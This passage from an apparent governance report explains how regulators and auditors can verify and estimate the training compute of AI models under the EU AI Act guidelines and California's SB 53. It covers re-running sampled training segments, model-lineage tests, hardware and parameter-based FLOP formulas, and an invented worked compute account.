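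Choi and colleagues also had the developer derive its random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in the dataset changes both. This makes it very hard to invent a second training history that leads to the same final weights.

#### How many segments to check

The auditor can't repeat a whole frontier training run but can check a random sample of its segments, and that sample can be quite small. If a fraction *s* of the segments is false and the auditor checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that checking 29 segments gives a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fabricated. If only 1% is false, checking 29 segments gives about a 25% chance, and reaching 95% takes 299.

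If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is divided into 1,000 equal segments, checking 29 of them takes 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 200,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Shorter segments would reduce the compute needed for checking but require more checkpoints. The developer must not know which segments the auditor will choose until it has deposited all the hashes. Otherwise, it could report honestly only on the segments it expects to be checked.

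*SciCheck*'s experiments used models with at most 500,000 weights, so they are of little help with the practical problems of checking a frontier model. But when the researchers filled the missing part of a training record with slightly altered statistics from the genuine part, none of their statistical detectors did much better than chance, so plausible training curves are poor evidence that the training took place.

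#### Larger models and different chips

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested re-running on more realistic workloads, including post-training of the language model Qwen3. They compared gradients, the signals that determine each weight update, and set the tolerance by running the same training honestly on different GPUs. When they varied the dataset, input length and GPU, the method wrongly rejected honest work 0.055% of the time on average and 1.1% at worst. It added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial work of setting the tolerance.

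None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one designed to stay within the tolerance. An earlier memorisation-based method failed in at least one of the same settings. But their attacks mostly involved skipping or tampering with work, because they wanted to protect customers from a contractor that cuts corners. Extra training should also change a segment's result, though they don't list it among their attacks.

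Reinforcement learning is harder to check. The method from Choi and colleagues requires the training data to be fixed in advance, but rollouts don't exist until the model generates them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this among the method's unsolved limitations. An auditor could still repeat the weight updates using saved rollouts, but this wouldn't measure the compute used for rollouts the developer discarded. That compute counts toward the EU total, so the auditor would have to estimate it from the hours used by the generation jobs.

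The auditor also needs access to the training data, weights and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest using a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. If the auditor lacks suitable hardware, the developer could repeat a chosen segment itself, saving checkpoints more often until the pieces between them are small enough for the auditor to re-run.

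### Testing whether one model descends from another

Re-running training checks the history that the developer has declared, while tests of descent can reveal an earlier model that the developer left out. For example, a developer might claim that a new model started from random weights when it started from last year's model, whose training compute should also count.

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model tends to resemble its parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests for this resemblance by matching the internal units of two models. The order of these units is arbitrary in independently trained models, so unit 12 in one should match unit 12 in the other only by chance. If the units match in order far more often than chance allows, the models share an origin. The test worked even on a model that had trained on 750 billion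 more tokens than its parent. Rearranging the units defeats this version of the test, but the paper also presents one that withstands rearrangement and can identify individual layers copied from another model.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether one model descends from another that requires only querying the suspected descendant. Models predict text from late in training better than text from early on, and some of this difference survives fine-tuning. If the new model predicts last year's training data better the later it appeared in last year's run, it probably descends from last year's model. The auditor needs the original order of the data, which a good ledger would preserve.

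A third approach compares small samples of the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, read between 100 and 300 megabytes of a typical model instead of the full 15 gigabytes. They could also estimate the proportions in a merge if they knew which models might be in it, in one case to within 0.011 of the published proportions.

It also matters which model is the parent, because a parent's compute counts toward its child but not the other way round. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers this from how well each model predicts the training examples for different tasks, since a child usually keeps its parent's improvements and adds one of its own.

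| Test | What the auditor needs | Result | Misses or excludes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | both models' weights | found all 69 related pairs among 210 | distillation |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | queries and the order of training data | strong evidence for all but six of over 40 fine-tuned models | parents whose data order is unknown |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | samples of the weights | 13 of 13 parents correct; no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs | distillation; changes in the number of layers |
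| Ogawa and colleagues | prediction scores and training examples | 74% of parents correct | merges; models missing from the set |

"Strong evidence" in the table means that a match at least as close would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million tests. The perfect scores come from small samples. The test raised no false alarms in 107 pairs and identified all 13 parents correctly, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%, and it could still miss about a fifth of parents.

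Similar models that don't share weights are a particular risk for compute accounting, because a false match could add a whole pre-training run to the total. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared over 110 pairs and found that earlier methods often confused unrelated models with models of different sizes from the same series, while its own measure separated these groups better. Tests based on a model's answers can have a similar problem. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of two independent medical models that answer alike because they do the same job.

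A positive result is therefore a reason to ask the developer for an explanation, and preferably to run a second kind of test. It shows that the models are related, but not how much compute the missing training took. A negative result doesn't rule out distillation or shared synthetic data, since neither requires the new model to inherit weights. To detect those, the auditor has to rely on the ledger's dataset records.

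### The purpose of an experiment

Suppose the ledger lists a run of 4 × 10²³ FLOP as an ablation. The auditor can confirm that the hours match the invoice and that no later job loaded the run's checkpoint. The developer also says researchers read the results and deleted the weights. But a program might have used the results to choose the settings for the main run, in which case the Commission's exclusion for lessons learnt by humans may not apply. Someone might also have copied the weights to another cluster before deleting them.

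Keeping one checkpoint from every large experiment or abandoned run would help with the second possibility, because the auditor could test whether the released model descends from that checkpoint. Storing even a 200-gigabyte checkpoint is a small burden for a run of this size.

Plans, messages and code changes from the time of a run are the best evidence of its purpose. If the researchers wrote down before the run what they wanted to learn, and one of them changed a setting in the main run afterwards, the developer's account of the purpose is believable. It could still be incomplete, since the run might also have produced data that nobody recorded.

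Erben and colleagues suggest two checks that don't depend on the developer's records. A regulator could investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, although better training methods also produce this result. It could also protect employees who expose false figures. The second check may be more useful when the dispute is about an experiment's purpose, because the people who ran the experiment usually know why they did it and what happened to the results.

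## From GPU-hours to a figure under each rule

A compute ledger identifies the jobs behind a model, but cloud providers charge by the hour and the laws set their thresholds in operations. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two ways to estimate the number of operations, one based on the hardware and the other on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Developers may use either, or any other method, as long as they document their assumptions and the uncertainty in the result. California's SB 53 doesn't prescribe a method, so developers can use the same calculations there.

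### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of accelerators, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is each one's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is their average utilisation.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 20,000 H100s for 102.4 days, or about 8.85 million seconds. The Commission puts the H100's peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (989 TFLOP per second). At 40% utilisation, the run uses 20,000 × 8.85 × 10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 7.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

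The formula also works with GPU-hours from a bill, because N × L is the total accelerator time. An H100 can perform 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour at full speed and 1.42 × 10¹⁸ at 40% of that speed. The run above used about 49.2 million GPU-hours.

If the number of accelerators changes during training, the Commission suggests applying the formula to each period and adding the results. For a mixture of chips, it uses an average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type. That average is right only if all the chips ran for the same time at the same utilisation, so calculating each type separately is safer.

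Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four inputs. The Commission assumes 50% in its own examples and doesn't explain the choice. One example is an image model trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100, which has a peak of about 300 TFLOP per second. The total is 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP at 50% utilisation, just above the threshold for general-purpose models, but it would fall just below the threshold at 46%.

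Developers can also overestimate compute by misreading their own monitoring data. Many tools report "GPU utilisation" as the share of time in which a chip was doing anything, so a chip can show 95% while running at 40% of its peak speed. Putting 95% into the formula for the run above would give 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 7.0 × 10²⁵.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, reveals little about how a developer trains its models, and captures every operation on the chips, whatever the training technique. Capturing everything is a drawback under the EU rules because the annex excludes some techniques and the method can't separate two processes that share a GPU. To keep excluded work out of the figure, a developer would have to run it as separate jobs, preferably on separate machines.

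Erben and colleagues also think regulators should accept cluster-wide averages instead of logs for every GPU. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and individual logs would be unwieldy.

### Estimating from weights and tokens

The second formula uses the number of parameters, P, and the number of training tokens, D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the sum of about two operations in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which calculates both how to change each weight and the error signal to send back to earlier layers. If the model in the example has 500 billion weights and trains on 23.3 trillion tokens, the formula gives 7.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the hardware estimate.

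Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how many weights and tokens it will use, so this method suits the forecast that the Commission expects. It can also give a separate figure for each stage of training, which the EU's exclusions require. However, developers can misapply the formula because it is so short.

D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 2.6 billion parameters that made 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset as D would give a figure 164 times too low.

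The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, Erben and colleagues count only the parameters active for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token, counting all of them would make the estimate 15 times too high.

Freezing some of the weights during fine-tuning also reduces the count. Erben and colleagues use four operations per token for a frozen weight instead of six, because the algorithm doesn't compute an update for it. If a developer trains 10 billion of a model's 100 billion weights on a trillion tokens, this gives 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 6 × 10²³. That figure may still be too high if the frozen layers come first, because the algorithm then doesn't have to pass gradients back through them.

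Long texts have the opposite effect, because the formula leaves out the computation a language model uses to compare each token with the others in the text, which grows with the text's length. This hardly mattered for Llama 3.1, where Erben and colleagues compared the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. Meta had mostly used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and texts of 131,000 tokens made up only about 5% of the training.

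The Commission's test for when the short formula is good enough appears to contain a slip. According to a footnote, the number of parameters should be significantly larger than a twelfth of the number of input tokens. For an input of 131,000 tokens, a twelfth is about 11,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that. The 2020 scaling laws paper that the annex cites instead compares this twelfth with the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Llama 3.1's width of 16,384 is far above a twelfth of 8,000 but not far above a twelfth of 131,000. A developer that trains mainly on very long texts should therefore do the detailed calculation, even though its model passes the test as written.

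For jobs that only run a model, such as generating synthetic data, the multiplier is 2 instead of 6. Reinforcement learning uses both multipliers. Suppose the 500-billion-weight model generates 8 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on 4 trillion of them. Generation takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, for a total of 2.0 × 10²⁵. A developer that applied the usual formula to only the 4 trillion training tokens would miss 40% of the total.

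### Number formats and repeated calculations

Erben and colleagues agree with the Commission that operations at all precisions should count equally. They reason that a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

Precision still affects the hardware estimate, because halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed. If the developer in the example had trained in an 8-bit format and achieved 40% of the higher peak, its 49.2 million GPU-hours would amount to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The peak speed and the utilisation must refer to the same format, because combining the 16-bit peak with a utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak gives half the true figure. When one chip uses several formats at once, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak for the smallest format, which may overstate the total but won't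 understate it.

Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit speed of about 1,980 TFLOP per second for the H100, but that figure applies only to calculations in which half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern. The right figure for ordinary training is 989 TFLOP per second.

Some experimental models store each weight in a single bit, which replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could then fall to as little as 0.16, based on the energy saved. That would reduce a run of 7.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Their adjustment is hard to reconcile with counting all operations equally, because an addition is still one operation however little energy it uses.

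The guidelines don't specify how to treat integer operations, which SB 53 expressly counts. A developer that generated its synthetic data in an 8-bit integer format could argue that the EU count should exclude those operations because none were floating-point. The AI Act's wording supports this argument, but its purpose doesn't, because the format makes little difference to what the new model learns from the data.

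The Commission excludes the recomputation of activations. A developer that recomputes all of them performs an extra forward pass, so each weight takes eight operations per token instead of six. The parameter formula leaves out the extra two, but the hardware formula does so only if the utilisation figure excludes them. If that figure comes from counters on the chips, the result could be a third too high, and the run in the example would appear as 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

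SB 53 has no such exclusion. The repeated operations arguably count as part of the computing for the original training run, so a Californian developer near the threshold should know how many there were.

### How far the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database, for models whose developers had published enough detail to use both methods. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were much further apart. The estimates were also strongly correlated, but models in such databases can differ in size by factors of thousands, so the correlation is of limited help near a threshold.

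The study proposes combining the two figures by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the parameter method gives 7.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the hardware method gives 9.8 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is 8.3 × 10²⁵. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, but each differs from the reported figure by a factor of only 1.18. The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, apparently by mistake, but that gives 8.2 × 10²⁵, which is almost the same.

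Any number between two estimates is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so the drop in the factor from 1.4 to 1.18 isn't evidence that the average is closer to the truth.

Averaging the parameter and hardware estimates can give a less accurate figure than using the better one alone. For an ordinary pre-training run, the developer knows the number of weights exactly and the number of tokens almost exactly, but its utilisation figure may be a guess. The parameter estimate is probably better in that case, and the hardware estimate is more useful as a check on it. For a complicated reinforcement-learning run with many small jobs and poor token records, the hardware estimate may be better.

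The check works only if the two estimates are independent, which they often aren't. Developers commonly measure utilisation by counting the tokens processed per second, multiplying by the operations each token should take, and dividing by the chips' peak speed. If a developer puts that percentage into the hardware formula, both estimates rely on the same counts of weights and tokens, so they agree even if the token count is wrong. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from the chips' own counters, corrected for any recomputation.

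Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report both estimates so that a regulator could look for inconsistencies. They suggested treating a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance. That would catch only gross misreporting, since a developer with a true total of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 6 × 10²⁴ without reaching the tenfold limit. The Commission requires neither dual reporting nor an average.

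The geometric mean does have one practical advantage under the Commission's rules, which say an estimate should be accurate to within 30%. In the example above, if the lower figure of 7.0 × 10²⁵ were reported, the higher one would be 40% above it, outside the margin. Both figures are within 30% of their geometric mean, and this would hold until they differed by a factor of about 1.7.

### A worked account

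In this invented example, a developer rents H100s from one cloud provider for a year and trains the 500-billion-weight model from the earlier examples. All the work uses 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the developer doesn't recompute activations. It keeps its synthetic data private. It abandons one run, which yields nothing except what the staff learn from it. The staff also read the results of the ablations.

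| Work | FLOP | Utilisation | GPU-hours | EU count for 10²⁵ | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 40% | 49.2m | included | included |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 20% | 28.1m | included | included |
| Private synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 25% | 16.9m | included | unclear |
| Ablations | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 35% | 16.0m | excluded | probably excluded |
| Abandoned run | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | 8.4m | probably excluded | probably excluded |
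| Evaluations | 0.3 × 10²⁵ | 25% | 3.4m | excluded | probably excluded |
| Fine-tuning another firm's model | 0.2 × 10²⁵ | 35% | 1.6m | belongs to the other model | belongs to the other model |
| Idle | none | none | 10.0m | nothing to count | nothing to count |
| **Whole account** | **1.42 × 10²⁶** | **30%** | **133.5m** | **1.05 × 10²⁶** | **9.0 × 10²⁵** |

The hours don't add up exactly because of rounding. The last row totals the included work in the two right-hand columns.

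Someone with only the invoice might assume a typical utilisation of 40% and convert the 133.5 million GPU-hours to 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1.8 times the EU figure and more than twice the Californian one. Slightly over half of the excess over the EU figure comes from the assumed utilisation, because the account's actual average was only 30%, including idle time. The rest comes from jobs that don't count toward this model.

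Utilisation matters even if the developer counts the right jobs. Pre-training and reinforcement learning together used 77.2 million GPU-hours. Assuming 40% utilisation for both, they come to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold. But reinforcement learning ran at 20%, so the true total is 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

The model is far over the EU threshold, but its status in California depends on the doubtful rows. Adding either the synthetic data (for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁶) or the abandoned run (for a total of 1.02 × 10²⁶) would make it a frontier model. Adding only the evaluations would bring the total to 9.3 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold.

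The synthetic data is a greater risk for the developer than the abandoned run, because the argument for counting it is stronger. Treating the model as covered might be simpler, since most companies would publish the contents of the basic transparency report anyway. The decision is harder for a developer with revenue above $500 million if this would be its first frontier model, because the developer would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

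The developer needs a separate calculation for the other firm's model. The developer used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to fine-tune that model, which is below the Commission's one-third threshold if the original training took more than 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. SB 53 has no such threshold, so under that law the developer needs to determine whether the original firm's compute makes the fine-tuned model a frontier model.

#### The same account at a tenth of the size

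Now suppose every job were ten times smaller. The account would contain 13.35 million GPU-hours and 1.42 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if everything counted toward the model, its total would be only a seventh of California's threshold.

Pre-training and reinforcement learning come to 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The synthetic data adds 1.5 × 10²⁴, which takes the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

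A developer could easily miss that the model crosses the threshold. If it counted only weight updates, it would leave out the rollouts and the synthetic data and get 8.2 × 10²⁴. If it included the rollouts, it would get 9.0 × 10²⁴ and might think it had counted all of its training. Generating the synthetic data takes the model over the threshold, but that job did not train any model and may have finished months before pre-training began.

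If the developer had published the synthetic data well before training, the total would be 9.0 × 10²⁴. The abandoned run would then matter, because counting it would bring the model to 1.02 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

### A margin wider than the gap

The Commission measures its 30% margin against the figure the developer reports. An estimate of 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore acceptable if the developer believes the true amount is between 6.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.17 × 10²⁶. For an estimate of 1.05 × 10²⁶, the range is 7.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.37 × 10²⁶.

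In the larger account, the totals under the two definitions differ by 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17% of the smaller total. The permitted error of 30% on the smaller total is 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the difference. An outsider who saw only the two totals and their 30% margins couldn't tell whether they came from different definitions or from two measurements of the same work.

More precise measurement would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't remove the difference between the definitions. If pre-training had taken 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 7.0 × 10²⁵, both totals would rise by the same amount and remain 1.5 × 10²⁵ apart, because the gap depends only on the synthetic data. Even if the developer had overestimated the compute for synthetic data by 0.45 × 10²⁵, or 30% of the figure in the table, adding the remaining 1.05 × 10²⁵ would still bring the Californian total to just over 10²⁶.

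The threshold in *California SB 53* (2025) has no margin of error. If a developer carefully estimates 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and the true number is 1.01 × 10²⁶, the model is still a frontier model. The statute protects some reasonable, good-faith statements about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks, but it doesn't protect a mistaken count of operations.

Developers can't subtract the EU margin from their estimates, either. The Commission asks for their "best judgement", so a developer whose best estimate is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP can't report the bottom of the range, 7.4 × 10²⁴, and skip the notification. The margin also doesn't let the developer in the smaller account leave out its synthetic data.

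If a developer's estimate is above 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model is over the EU threshold even at the bottom of the margin. If the estimate is below 7.7 × 10²⁴, the model is under the threshold even at the top. An estimate between those figures can meet the Commission's standard of accuracy and still leave the model's status in doubt. Both totals for the smaller account, 9.0 × 10²⁴ and 1.05 × 10²⁵, fall in this range.

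A developer in that range should first improve the estimate for its largest row. In the smaller account, a 10% error in pre-training is 7 × 10²³ FLOP, while a 40% error in the synthetic data is only 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission applies the 30% error margin to the total, so a rough estimate for a small row may be acceptable if the large rows are accurate.

### Which records support which rows

The invoice for the larger account shows that the developer paid for 133.5 million H100-hours. It may also show part of the idle time, but none of the other rows. At full speed, those hours could provide 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the invoice doesn't prove that the model is below California's threshold. The smaller account has the same problem with the EU threshold, because its hours could provide 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

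An analyst can identify the pre-training run in job records by its size. If the abandoned run used the same machines, it would appear as a large job that stopped after about 17 days. If the jobs were named accurately, the analyst could also identify the ablations, evaluations, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but synthetic data generation is harder to identify.

The next table shows how the estimate changes as better records become available. The first three rows assume a flat 40% utilisation, and the third also assumes that the job names were accurate enough to identify all the work the EU count excludes.

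| Records | GPU-hours counted | Estimated EU total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice | 133.5m | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Job records, without idle time | 123.5m | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Job records, without excluded work | 94.1m | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Ledger, with FLOP for each job | 94.1m | 1.05 × 10²⁶ |

The last step lowers the estimate without removing any jobs. The developer can use the weights and tokens recorded in the ledger instead of assuming that reinforcement learning and data generation ran as efficiently as pre-training. Good utilisation measurements for each job would have much the same effect.

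The ledger's checkpoint hashes and dataset records can also confirm rows that could otherwise only be inferred from job names, such as the fine-tuning of another firm's model and the private synthetic data. For reinforcement learning, the ledger should record how many tokens were generated and how many were used for training.

Whether the ablations and the abandoned run count is harder to establish, because the ledger could omit a later job that used their checkpoints. If the main pre-training run had started from the abandoned run's last checkpoint, another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would count under both rules. The EU total would rise to 1.17 × 10²⁶, and the Californian total would rise from 9.0 × 10²⁵ to 1.02 × 10²⁶, even without the synthetic data.
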